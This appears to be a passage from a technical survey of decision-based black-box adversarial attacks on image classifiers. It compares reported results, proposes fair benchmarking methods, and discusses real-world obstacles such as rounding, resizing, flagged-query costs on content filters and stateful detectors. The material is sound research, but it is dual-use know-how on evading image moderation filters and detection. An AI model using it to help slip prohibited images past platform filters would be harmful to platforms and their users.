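For untargeted attacks, surrogates help most at the start. After 2,000 queries, PARS-OPT with two surrogates has a perturbation less than half the size of ARS-OPT-S's, but the gap is small after 10,000. By then a smooth subspace helps about as much as one good surrogate. The Biased Boundary Attack also starts well, but it ends with a much larger perturbation than Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate.

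Searching a subspace doesn't combine well with borrowing directions from surrogate models. Adding the subspace to PARS-OPT with two surrogates doubles the perturbation after 2,000 queries, and it is still slightly larger after 10,000 than without the subspace.

In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT loses its early lead and ends up behind Sign-OPT, even with two surrogates. It did even worse in Ma and colleagues' targeted attacks on ViT, where the mean perturbation size after 20,000 queries was 8.3 for Sign-OPT (which uses no surrogate), 11.1 for Prior-OPT with one surrogate, and 12.7 for Prior-OPT with two.

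One reason is that the surrogate may not predict the target class anywhere along the current direction. The attack then has to choose a different class on the surrogate, so the gradient it gets is for a different boundary. Perturbations made entirely on surrogates are also less effective when the attacker chooses the label. According to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), one standard method fooled some models up to 87.9% of the time when any wrong label would do, but at best about 20% of the time with a chosen label.

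The surrogates help somewhat here, since Prior-Sign-OPT, which gives them little weight, comfortably beats Sign-OPT at 20,000 queries. The problem seems to be that Prior-OPT relies on them too heavily late in the attack. Ma and colleagues found that in targeted attacks, Prior-OPT does better than Prior-Sign-OPT below about 5,000 queries and worse above. With the subspace, even the surrogates' small benefit disappears, and ARS-OPT-S, which uses no surrogates, has the smallest targeted perturbation in the table.

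Surrogates can also supply the starting direction. Ma and colleagues first attacked the surrogate alone and used the result to start Prior-OPT on Inception-v4. In untargeted attacks, this reduced the mean perturbation size after 2,000 queries to 12.2, from 18.1 with a random start, but after 10,000 queries the mean was slightly larger than with a random start (4.5 against 4.0).

### When querying the target adds little

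Another family of attacks relies almost entirely on surrogates. The attacker crafts a perturbation on several surrogates together, submits it, and uses the target's answers to adjust each surrogate's weight. Cai and Asif's version, BASES, succeeded in targeted attacks after an average of three queries with 20 surrogates. Maho (2023) notes in *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack* that such attacks need few queries or none if the attacker has a public model similar enough to the target.

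*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether refining an attack with queries helps. It compared eight attacks, including BASES, that use between 3 and 20 surrogates in their original papers. The tests covered surrogates from the target's own family and from other families, as well as targets trained to resist attacks. *TransferBench* reports little or no benefit from the refinement. Submitting candidates only to check whether they worked, without changing the weights, did better than the refinement methods. Success depended mostly on how similar the surrogates were to the target.

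This finding doesn't carry over directly to Prior-OPT. In its main form, BASES adjusts the weights according to whether the target's loss rises or falls, which requires scores. The benchmark's abstract, poster and slides don't specify whether the target returned scores or only labels. The benchmark also counts successes and the queries per success, while Ma and colleagues track how small the perturbation becomes over thousands of queries.

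The two results are compatible. Cai and Asif describe their method as reducing the search to one dimension per surrogate. Searching so few dimensions limits how much the attack can improve, because if the surrogates' combined directions miss most of the target's gradient, no choice of weights can make up for it. Prior-OPT adds random directions to every estimate, so it can keep improving after the surrogates stop helping. An attacker with good surrogates should still submit a few ready-made perturbations first, because each one takes a single query and may end the attack.

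## Why papers disagree about the same attack, and how to compare attacks fairly

Published perturbation sizes for the same attack on ImageNet differ by up to a factor of about ten at similar query counts. The next table lists three conflicts, all from untargeted attacks.

| Attack | One result | A conflicting result |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Median 2.30 after 5,000 queries (Chen and colleagues, ResNet-50) | Mean 26.31 after 4,000 queries (Xu and colleagues, Inception-v4) |
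| SurFree | Mean 2.72 after 10,000 queries (Maho and colleagues, ResNet-18) | Mean 13.82 after 10,000 queries (Xu and colleagues, Inception-v4) |
| Boundary Attack | Median 2.71 after 20,000 queries (Chen and colleagues, ResNet-50) | Mean 5.98 after 123,407 queries (Cheng and colleagues, ResNet-50) |

The rankings conflict too. SurFree had a smaller mean perturbation than HopSkipJumpAttack after 10,000 queries in the tests by Maho and colleagues, who designed SurFree, but a larger one in the tests by Xu and colleagues. None of these groups repeated another group's experiment while changing one thing at a time, so most explanations of the conflicts are inferences. But the published figures are detailed enough to measure some causes and rule out others.

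### HopSkipJumpAttack: the gap is in the untargeted results

A smooth curve through Chen and colleagues' medians gives a median perturbation size of about 2.8 after 4,000 queries. The mean of 26.31 is about nine times as large.

Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median. When PARS-OPT attacked CLIP with two surrogate models, the mean perturbation size after 2,000 queries was 18.67, but 48.7% of the images were under 12.3, so the median was slightly above 12.3 and the mean was about 1.5 times the median. Image size also matters, because the same average change per pixel value gives an L2 size 1.33 times as large at 299×299 pixels as at 224×224. If both factors apply to HopSkipJumpAttack, together they explain a factor of two.

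The papers probably don't differ in pixel scale or in how they count queries, because either difference would distort targeted and untargeted results alike, and the targeted results agree well. In the next table, Xu and colleagues' figures at 5,000 queries are midpoints between their results at 4,000 and 6,000. The last row shows every size divided by 1.33 to allow for the larger image.

| HopSkipJumpAttack results | Untargeted, 5,000 queries | Targeted, 5,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
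|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ResNet-50, median | 2.30 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Xu and colleagues, Swin Transformer, mean | 22.6 | 35.0 | 12.75 |
| Xu and colleagues, Inception-v4, mean, rescaled | 16.6 | 40.5 | 14.6 |

The sizes for targeted attacks differ by at most about a third, while those for untargeted attacks differ by a factor of seven to ten. So the main cause must affect untargeted attacks much more than targeted ones.

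The starting image is the most likely explanation for the disagreement. In both papers a targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class, and the distance between two photographs doesn't depend on the classifier. An untargeted attack usually starts from noise strong enough to change the label, so its starting distance depends on both the classifier and how the code adds the noise. Chen and colleagues' untargeted runs started at a distance of about 37 from the original. In the later experiment, HopSkipJumpAttack's mean distance was still 44.5 on Inception-v4 and 45.9 on Swin after 2,000 queries. Those runs apparently needed at least 2,000 queries to get as close as Chen and colleagues' runs were at the start.

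This explanation could still be wrong, because several differences may happen to cancel out in the targeted columns. For example, Chen and colleagues drew target labels at random, while Xu and colleagues used the next class in ImageNet's list, which is probably easier to reach.

Results for HopSkipJumpAttack also differ when the network, the goal and the statistic are the same. These are untargeted medians on ResNet-50.

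| Measured by | Photographs | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 100, from ten classes | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Rahmati and colleagues | 350 | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| Reza and colleagues | 1,000 | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |

The lower two rows agree to within 9%, but those papers share authors and may share code. Chen and colleagues, who designed the attack, got perturbations 27% to 55% smaller. Shukla and colleagues got much worse results than any of these. They attacked ResNet-50 too, but only 14.8% of their images had perturbations of 10 or below after 1,000 queries, compared with at least half of Chen and colleagues' images, whose median was 9.75. Differences in the photographs, trained weights, starting images and code could all contribute, and the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

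### GeoDA and SurFree: how rankings flip

The cause of GeoDA's change of rank is clearer because both results come from one paper. On Inception-v4, GeoDA ranked seventh of the eleven attacks that use no surrogate, with a mean size of 9.69 after 10,000 untargeted queries. On Swin, it ranked last, with 19.12. AHA fell from fourth on Inception-v4 to tenth on Swin. Xu and colleagues used the same statistic, size limit rule and set of attacks for both networks, so the difference comes from the target, including its image size and the starting images used with it.

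It is less clear why Swin is so hard for GeoDA. Rahmati and colleagues used ten photographs to tune how GeoDA divides its queries between iterations, years before anyone attacked Swin with it. A boundary that curves differently would need a different division, so GeoDA's poor result may come partly from old settings.

Both of the conflicting SurFree results are mean distances after 10,000 queries. Image size can't be the main reason for the difference either, because the mean on Swin was 13.06 at 224×224 pixels. As with HopSkipJumpAttack, the later runs seem to have started much farther from the original images. Maho and colleagues tried many versions of SurFree on ResNet-18, and even the slowest of those compared earlier had a mean of 32.08 after only 100 queries. In the later tests, the mean was still 38.48 on Inception-v4 and 34.28 on Swin after 2,000 queries.

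SurFree may also have run without its usual search patterns. The results table by Xu and colleagues marks it as an attack without dimension reduction, and in Maho and colleagues' tests, replacing the JPEG-style block patterns with individual pixel values made the mean size after 1,000 queries 68% larger. HopSkipJumpAttack's mean after 10,000 queries was 28% larger than SurFree's in their comparison, so a 68% increase in SurFree's mean would be enough to reverse the ranking. But the mark may only describe how the table classifies the attack, and the version tested may still have used the block patterns.

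The two papers do agree about the early part of the attack. In untargeted attacks, SurFree was ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack after 2,000 queries on both newer networks. HopSkipJumpAttack caught up at about 4,000 queries on Inception-v4 and about 5,800 on Swin. With a budget of 3,000 queries, SurFree would have finished ahead on both networks.

### The Boundary Attack's missing 100,000 queries

Chen et al. and Cheng et al. both tested the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 with 100 photographs, but it took far fewer queries in Chen et al.'s test. Both papers also ran Opt-attack, which helps narrow down the cause of the difference.

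Opt-attack reached a median of 5.26 after 20,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' results, but in Cheng and colleagues' results its mean reached 5.26 only after about 114,000 queries, nearly six times as many. The gap is larger for the Boundary Attack, which reached a median of 2.71 after 20,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' test. In Cheng and colleagues' test, its mean was still 3.77 after 260,797 queries, more than 13 times as many.

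Something that affects both attacks, such as the use of medians, easier photographs or closer starting images, could therefore account for a factor of about six. The remaining factor of two or more must come from something that affects the Boundary Attack more, probably its implementation or step-size settings. This remaining factor was enough to reverse the ranking. In the paper that introduced Opt-attack, it needed fewer queries than the Boundary Attack, but in Chen and colleagues' test it needed 20,000 more.

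### How much the choice of images matters

In the 2025 version of BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the choice of images could cause papers to disagree. They drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one image per class, and repeated their L∞ attacks on every set. Success rates and average query counts hardly changed between sets, and the attacks ranked in the same order. However, results differed greatly between individual images of the same class.

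Both findings follow from a short calculation. If a result for one image lies between 0 and M, its variance is at most M²/4. The average over n independently chosen images then has a standard deviation of at most

M / (2√n).

A success rate has M = 1, so its standard deviation over 1,000 images is at most 1.6 percentage points. This limit rises to 2.7 points with 350 images, 3.5 with 200, 5 with 100, and 7.1 with 50. If queries are capped at 10,000 per image, the average query count over 1,000 images has a standard deviation of at most 158 queries.

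If each test used a random sample of 100 or more photographs, chance therefore can't explain why 14.8% of the images were under size 10 in one test of HopSkipJumpAttack and at least 50% were in another. But the formula doesn't cover deliberate choices. Chen and colleagues took their 100 photographs from ten classes, which may be easier or harder to attack than average, and using more photographs from the same classes wouldn't correct for that.

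Zheng and colleagues also found that for some images, every attack either failed or needed many queries. They attribute this to the images' distance from the decision boundary, which is plausible, but their evidence comes from pictures of the boundary in two-dimensional slices. Each slice shows only two of 150,528 dimensions, so the nearest boundary point may lie outside every slice.

If the same images are hard for every attack, running competing attacks on the same images and comparing the results image by image gives a more precise comparison. Suppose attacks A and B each try 1,000 photographs. A succeeds on 650 and B on 630, and their results differ on 60 photographs, with only A succeeding on 40 and only B on 20. If each attack had been tested on different photographs, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points and would be weak evidence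 that A is better. With the same photographs, only the 60 disagreements add noise, so the standard deviation is about √60/1,000, or 0.8 points, and A's lead is probably real. Readers can do this calculation only if the paper publishes a result for each image.

### Some classifiers are harder, even under the same name

In the same benchmark, Zheng and colleagues compared untargeted L∞ attacks on five networks by dividing the average query count by the success rate. For most attacks, this ratio was higher on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The older Inception-v3 was as hard to attack as the newer networks with some methods, including Sign-OPT.

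They attribute the difference to smoother, less fragmented boundaries, again based on two-dimensional slices. Accuracy on unaltered photographs may also explain it, since a network that recognises more photographs may also recognise them with a larger margin. That accuracy was 74.2% for VGG-19, 76.1% for ResNet-50, 77.3% for Inception-v3 and 81.1% for ViT-B/16, which roughly matches the order of difficulty.

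The type of architecture alone doesn't predict how hard a network is to attack, since Sign-OPT needed about as many queries on ViT as on ResNet-101 in Ma and colleagues' L2 tests. Even networks with the same architecture can differ in difficulty, because their weights can differ. Zheng and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and copies trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks. In targeted tests, attacks succeeded much less often on the resistant copies, but the average query counts were similar. Those averages covered only successful attacks, so they reflected almost none of the training's effect.

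Image size complicates comparisons further. A smaller image is easier to search but leaves less room for a perturbation, and the balance depends on the norm. The calculations for estimating the boundary normal favour small images, but when Zheng and colleagues resized photographs to between 32×32 and 400×400 pixels, L∞ attacks succeeded less often on the smaller ones. An L∞ limit of 0.03 allows a perturbation with an L2 size of up to 11.6 at 224×224 pixels, but only 1.7 at 32×32. Dividing by 1.33, as in the HopSkipJumpAttack table, corrects only for the units.

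### Baselines that know less

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and classified them by whether the attacker can query the target, what each answer contains, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. They found that papers often compare a new attack with older ones that have less information.

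Giving only one attack access to surrogate models can change which attack looks better. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF, which uses gradients from surrogate models, compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They crafted perturbations on the surrogates, submitted those first, and ran the ordinary Square Attack only on the images where they failed. This combination averaged 117 queries, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF and 2,317 for Square Attack alone. It succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

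All three attacks see the score of every class, so their query counts don't apply to decision-based attacks. But the same kind of mismatch is easy to find in comparisons of decision-based attacks. After 2,000 untargeted queries on Inception-v4, PARS-OPT with two surrogates had a mean perturbation size of 9.91, and HopSkipJumpAttack, without surrogates, had 44.53. Xu and colleagues also include a fairer comparison, Prior-OPT with the same two surrogates. Its mean was 13.42 after 2,000 queries, and it was practically tied with PARS-OPT after 10,000. Most of PARS-OPT's lead over HopSkipJumpAttack evidently comes from the surrogates.

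A comparison should also include attacks that use less information, because an attack that can't beat them isn't making good use of its extra information. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a target that returns the top label and its probability. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, the Sign Flip Attack mostly did better, although it ignores the probability.

Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) complained in *Back in Black* that papers on new attacks often leave out other current methods. One attack they surveyed, qFool, produced smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries, but its paper gave no overall success rate. Without that rate, a reader can't tell for how many images the attack got the perturbation below any useful limit.

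### Two versions of the same code

The best evidence on faulty implementations comes from attacks that aren't decision-based. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 white-box attacks, which use the classifier's gradient. The implementations came from six public libraries and from the original authors. The benchmark leaves black-box attacks to future work.

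They score each implementation against an imaginary best attack, which has the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. For images that the classifier initially gets right, the score is equal to

(ε₀ − m) / (ε₀ − m*),

where ε₀ is the size at which the best attack has succeeded on every image, m is the mean size for the implementation, and m* is the mean for the best attack. Any size above ε₀ counts as ε₀, so a failure lowers the score without making the mean infinite. If ε₀ is 10, the best attack averages 2 and an implementation averages 4, the score is 6/8, or 75%.

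The APGD attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its original code but 26% with the version in the ART library, in a test that limits the sum of all pixel changes. ART restarted the attack from five random points by default, while the original code used one, so ART's version used up its budget before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, under the L2 norm, the original code scored only 36.2%, compared with 95.9% for a library that used a different loss function by default. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, including one that crashes an attack when it can't find a misclassified starting image for some of the photographs.

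These numbers don't transfer to decision-based attacks, but the same problem may affect them too. HopSkipJumpAttack's success rates fall in the DPAttack paper, and CGBA-H performs unusually poorly on ResNet-50 in runs by Duwe and colleagues. Neither result proves that the code was faulty, but each would justify checking it before ranking the attack.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Every attack should be tested on the same trained weights and the same photographs, at the same image size and pixel scale. The photographs should be a random sample from all classes, which avoids the doubt about Chen and colleagues' ten classes. The test needs at least two networks that differ in design, because GeoDA fell from seventh to last when the network changed. Targeted attacks also need the same target labels, chosen by a stated rule, because random labels and neighbouring labels probably differ in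 difficulty.

For each photograph, every attack should start from the same image. The HopSkipJumpAttack results suggest that the starting image can matter more than the choice of attack in the first few thousand queries. Papers should also report the starting distances, which would have made the conflict over HopSkipJumpAttack much easier to explain.

The experimenter should count queries outside the attack's own code. Cinà and colleagues wrap the classifier in a small program that counts every call, stops the attack when the budget runs out, and returns the best perturbation found so far. For a decision-based attack, the wrapper should return only the label to the attack. After each query, it can also record the distance from the original image to the closest successful image so far. That record is enough to calculate success rates and query counts for any limit on perturbation size, even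 if the attack moves away from its best image or returns the wrong one at the end.

A fair count includes the queries used to find or improve the starting image. Reza and colleagues' comparison of 50 starting pictures takes about 110 queries, and Sign-OPT's choice among 100 directions takes about 200. Those 200 queries are 20% of a 1,000-query budget but 2% of a 10,000-query budget, so leaving them out distorts small-budget comparisons most. If an attack finds no starting image for a photograph, that photograph should stay in the results as a failure. Zheng and colleagues, in their analysis of hard images, recorded query counts only for photographs where a decision-based attack had found a starting image, which leaves out some of the worst cases.

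Each attack also needs the same amount of tuning. Cinà and colleagues use each implementation's default settings. Zheng and colleagues use the settings recommended in the original papers. Where there are none, they search for good settings and keep them fixed across attack types. Both rules are easy to reproduce, but they favour attacks whose designers tuned them on similar networks. It would be fairer to try the same number of settings for every attack, using a separate set of photographs and the same query budget per trial. This would show whether GeoDA does poorly on Swin because of the attack itself or because of its old settings. For HopSkipJumpAttack, the trials should include smaller first batches, because starting at 10 probes gave shorter plateaus than starting at the usual 100.

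Finally, most of these attacks are random, so one run per photograph mixes the luck of the run with the difficulty of the image. If σ_i is the standard deviation between images and σ_r the standard deviation between runs on the same image, the average over n images with r runs each has a standard deviation of

√( (σ_i² + σ_r²/r) / n ).

Suppose query counts have a standard deviation of 3,000 between images and 1,000 between runs on the same image (σ_r). With one run on each of 1,000 images, the average query count has a standard deviation of 100. Five runs on each image reduce this only to 96, while one run on each of 5,000 images reduces it to 45 for the same number of queries. Adding images therefore improves the estimate of the overall average more than repeating runs. Some images still need repeated runs with different random seeds, because only these can measure σ_r and show whether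 a narrow lead on a fixed set of images would hold in another run.

### Reporting the results

Reporting a single number, such as the mean perturbation size after 10,000 queries, made most of these conflicts possible. Papers should plot the whole curve of perturbation size against queries, with the median and the upper and lower quartiles. When the upper quartile falls to a size limit, the attack has succeeded within that limit on three quarters of the images. Quartiles in both papers would show how much of HopSkipJumpAttack's ninefold gap comes from a few difficult images.

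A failed attack should stay in these calculations as a query count above the budget. With failures left out, the average counts for the resistant ResNet-50 copies looked normal, even though these models hindered the attacks mainly by making them fail.

A paper comparing attacks should report results at several limits on perturbation size, for example 3, 5, 10 and 20 at 224×224 pixels, because the ranking of GeoDA and QEBA reversed between limits of 30 and 10 in Maho and colleagues' tests. At other image sizes, the limits should grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. At least one combination of limit and query budget should be hard enough that the attacks often fail. RayS, ADBA and DPAttack all succeeded on every image within 5,000 queries under an L∞ limit of 0.05, so their success rates at that budget can't be used to rank them. Suya and colleagues recommend targeted attacks,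 smaller limits and resistant classifiers for this reason.

Attackers with different knowledge should be ranked separately. One list can cover attacks that use only the target model's labels, and another can cover attacks that use surrogate models, with the same surrogates for every attack. An attack with 30 example pictures of the target class also shouldn't be ranked against an attack with one, because GuidedRay's success rate within 1,000 queries roughly doubled when it had 30 pictures instead of one. It is less clear how to rank attacks that use low-frequency patterns. These patterns require nothing extra from the attacker and any attack can use them, so the simplest solution is to run each attack with and without them, as Xu and colleagues did for ARS-OPT.

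### Objections

This procedure takes 660 million queries for eleven attacks, 1,000 photographs, two networks, three runs and a budget of 10,000 queries. At the 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a commercial service would charge about $1.6 million. But researchers normally run the classifier themselves, and a machine that classifies 2,000 images a second would finish in about 92 hours. Curves and extra size limits require no more queries, because they come from the same runs. A group with less computing power can use fewer photographs and accept the larger uncertainty, which it can calculate in advance with the formula for the standard deviation. It can also limit the repeated runs to a tenth of the photographs.

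A more serious objection to using a shared starting image is that much of some attacks' efficiency comes from how they start. For example, DPAttack's pattern-driven search beat ADBA's search only when both started from DPAttack's own frequency-based noise. An experimenter who started both from uniform brightening would have concluded that the pattern-driven search is useless.

A fair comparison needs both tests. The first runs each attack with its own starting method and counts every query. This test should decide the main ranking because it measures what an attacker would actually get. The second gives all attacks the same starting images, which shows how much of the difference comes from the search. If an attack's rank changes between the two, as it might for HopSkipJumpAttack on Swin, the starting method is the first thing to investigate.

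Equal tuning has a similar weakness, because twenty trial settings may be plenty for an attack with one adjustable number and far too few for an attack with six. RayS has no step size to tune. Needing less tuning is partly a real advantage of simple attacks, since real attackers also have to tune their attacks. But a low rank after limited tuning doesn't prove that a complicated attack is weak, so papers should report results with the designers' own settings alongside the tuned ones.

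### Using the numbers that already exist

Almost every later paper includes HopSkipJumpAttack, but it is not a reliable yardstick for comparing published results, because the ratio of another attack's query count to HopSkipJumpAttack's can change from paper to paper. In Reza and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, SurFree needed about 40% fewer queries than HopSkipJumpAttack to bring the median perturbation size down to 5. In the later tests on Inception-v4, SurFree needed about 18% more queries than HopSkipJumpAttack to bring the mean down to 16.4.

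Comparisons within one table are safer, provided that the older attacks perform about as well as they did in their own papers on a similar network. If they do much worse, as HopSkipJumpAttack did in Shukla and colleagues' tests, the new attack's lead may partly reflect a poor run of the old one. Agreement between groups with no shared authors is better evidence. Maho and colleagues found that half their images were within size 5 after 2,000 SurFree queries on ResNet-18, and Reza and colleagues' median on ResNet-50 reached that size at about 2,300. The DPAttack paper reports 4,700 for SurFree on ResNet-50, about twice as many, so a published query count is reliable only to within a factor of about two, even for a fairly well-reproduced attack on similar networks.

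## What a bare query count leaves out

Nearly all published query counts come from laboratory tests. The researchers run the classifier themselves, the attack gives it unrounded numbers at exactly the right image size, and every query counts the same. A real service receives image files, usually resizes them, and may react to what people submit. Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two services run by Clarifai. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the few earlier tests on commercial systems used only three to five images, because the queries were expensive.

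### Rounding to whole brightness steps

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value in 8 bits, so a value can't change by less than 1/255. HopSkipJumpAttack's probes are far too small to store in such a file. At a distance of 10 from a 224×224 original, the smallest possible change, one step in one pixel value, is 59 times as long as a probe.

If the current image is a valid 8-bit file, every probe rounds back to that file, so all the answers are the same and the estimate of the boundary normal is zero. If the image's values lie at arbitrary points between two steps, a probe pushes about five of the 150,528 values across a rounding threshold, and each of those changes by a full step. The resulting change is almost at right angles (89.6 degrees) to the unrounded change that the attack adds to its sum. QEBA's correction, which uses the rounded change in the sum, helps in the second case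 but not in the first.

Rounding only the finished image does much less harm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, describes the loss of quality as slight. This rounding moves a 224×224 image by about 0.44, but in an essentially random direction, so the image typically moves only about 0.001 towards or away from the boundary.

Rounding to 8-bit values may still erase very small perturbations. The Boundary Attack's final perturbation on ResNet-50 has a size of 0.12, which is an average change of 0.08 of an 8-bit step per value. If the original is an 8-bit image and the change is spread evenly, rounding restores the original.

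Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured the effect of rounding every query. They attacked a ResNet-18 using 1,000 photographs and 5,000 queries per photograph, and recorded mean perturbation sizes.

| Attack | Unrounded, tuned | Rounded, default settings | Rounded, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | 3.6 | 29.1 | 5.0 |
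| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 32.2 | 83.6 | 45.6 |
| QEBA, targeted | 19.1 | 26.5 | 26.5 |

With its default settings, HopSkipJumpAttack barely works on rounded images. Tuning one step-size setting recovers most of the lost performance in the untargeted attack. If perturbations shrink with queries as they did in Rahmati and colleagues' tests, the attack without rounding would have reached a perturbation size of 5.0 after about 3,300 queries, so rounding raises the tuned attack's query count by roughly half.

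Attacks that flip signs under an L∞ limit change every pixel value by the same amount. That change survives rounding, but on 8-bit images it must be a whole number of steps of 1/255. RayS normally searches to a precision of 0.001, about a quarter of a step. On 8-bit images it has to stop at one step, so a new direction helps only if it brings the boundary at least one full step closer.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran RayS with this coarser search against a commercial filter for adult images, using 200 test images. It took 225 queries to reach a median L∞ perturbation of 32/255, which is easy to see. On a ResNet-50 without rounding, it reached 8/255 in 328 queries. They presume that rounding made the filter harder to attack, but the filter is also a different classifier with a different task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding.

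Researchers knew about the problem before most of these attacks existed. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) reported that black-box attacks had no efficient way to produce images with integer pixel values. It introduced an attack that can, but that attack needs the model's class probabilities.

### Resizing, cropping and compression

Many services also change an image's size before classifying it. Cropping a 256×256 image to 224×224 discards 23% of the pixels. Shrinking a 1,024×1,024 photograph to 224×224 by picking single pixels (nearest-neighbour resizing) discards about 95%. An attack that doesn't account for this changes the discarded pixels too, which enlarges the perturbation without affecting the label.

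The next table shows the mean perturbation sizes from Sitawarin and colleagues' tests of tuned, untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack. The last column converts them to a root-mean-square change per pixel value of the submitted image.

| What happens before classification | Mean L2 size | Change per value, in steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Cropping from 256×256 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024×1,024 | 16.5 | 2.4 |
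| Bilinear resizing from 1,024×1,024 | 25.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 6.4 |

They conclude that a single preprocessing step can make attacks up to seven times less effective. For resizing, much of that factor comes from how the change is measured. A 1,024×1,024 image has 21 times as many values as a 224×224 one, so the same average change has an L2 norm 4.6 times as large. This accounts for the whole increase with nearest-neighbour resizing. The attack still does worse than it could, because it changes 95% of the pixels unnecessarily. Compression and rounding don't change the image size, so the increase there reflects a real loss of effectiveness.

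More queries may not make up for ignoring preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues ran targeted QEBA with up to 50,000 queries against nearest-neighbour resizing and JPEG compression. The perturbation stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries and stayed larger than that of an attack that accounted for the preprocessing. An unaware attack may therefore never meet a strict size limit, however many queries it makes.

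An attacker who knows the preprocessing regains most of the attack's efficiency. The mean perturbation size was 3.7 for nearest-neighbour resizing and 3.9 for 8-bit rounding. Identifying an unknown resizing step took about 50 queries on average when the step was a common one, and about 630 when it could be any size in a wide range. The attacker has to do this only once per service, so over 1,000 images even 630 queries add less than one query per image.

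Resizing and cropping also affect attacks that rely on surrogates. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that many earlier tests left out the target's own resizing and cropping, and that the targets looked less vulnerable when these steps were included.

### When some queries cost more than others

A service that filters prohibited images takes action when it recognises one. For someone trying to get such an image through, the correct label is the expensive answer. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query with that answer "flagged" and write the cost of an attack as

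cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the additional cost of a flagged one. They measured both counts in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, treating each photograph's original class as the one the service flags. These are medians.

| Attack | Size limit | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-attack | L2, 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
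| Boundary Attack | L2, 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | L2, 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | L2, 10 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | L∞, 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | L∞, 8/255 | 328 | 244 | 74% |

About half of the queries that HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT make should return the correct label, because a nearly flat boundary divides their probes evenly. With the Boundary Attack and RayS, most of the changes they try bring back the correct label.

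Counting only flagged queries narrows some of the gaps between these attacks but doesn't change their order. Opt-attack uses 2.1 times as many queries as the Boundary Attack in total but only 1.3 times as many flagged ones. Under the L∞ limit, RayS's advantage over HopSkipJumpAttack falls from a factor of 11 to about 7.

The order does change for attacks designed to make fewer flagged queries by making more ordinary ones. Debenedetti and colleagues' redesigned Opt-attack needed 686 flagged queries, fewer than HopSkipJumpAttack, but roughly 1.7 million queries in total. By their formula, it beats HopSkipJumpAttack only if a flagged query counts more than about 6,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The trade-off is much better for RayS, whose flagged queries fell from 244 to about 103 while its ordinary queries rose 3.4-fold.

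"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" estimates from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The estimate is rough because platforms reveal little about their filters. But even at the lower ratio, flagged queries make up more than 99% of HopSkipJumpAttack's cost, so its total query count is almost irrelevant. Meta, Facebook's parent company, restricts an account for a day after seven violations. If 54% of queries are violations, an attack reaches that limit after about 13 queries.

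### Why long runs of similar images stand out

A defender can also look for an attack by checking for nearly identical images, whatever labels they get, since ordinary users rarely submit hundreds of them. When HopSkipJumpAttack is at a distance of 10 from the original image, two probes from the same batch are about 0.0001 apart. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 87 apart, judging by the starting distances in Chen and colleagues' targeted tests.

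*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposed in 2019 that services keep a history of queries and look for such sequences. Newer detectors store a compact summary of each image and compare every new query with the stored ones. Ali, Azad and colleagues review three of them in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. One, AdvQDet, uses an image network trained to give similar images similar summaries, and its designers report a first detection after 3 queries. Another, QPA, links similar queries in a graph and first detects Square Attack, a score-based method, after an average of 17.8 queries. DPAttack's median of 39 queries on ResNet-50 is low for a decision-based attack but well above both numbers.

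Detection requires storage and can raise false alarms. The AdvQDet paper calculates that storing 100 queries for each of a million users takes about 95 GB, or roughly one kilobyte per image. False alarms could be a more serious problem, since honest users also submit near-duplicates, such as several shots of the same scene. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 100 million honest queries would raise 100,000 false alarms. Ali and colleagues note that AdvQDet's original evaluation didn't report a false alarm rate.

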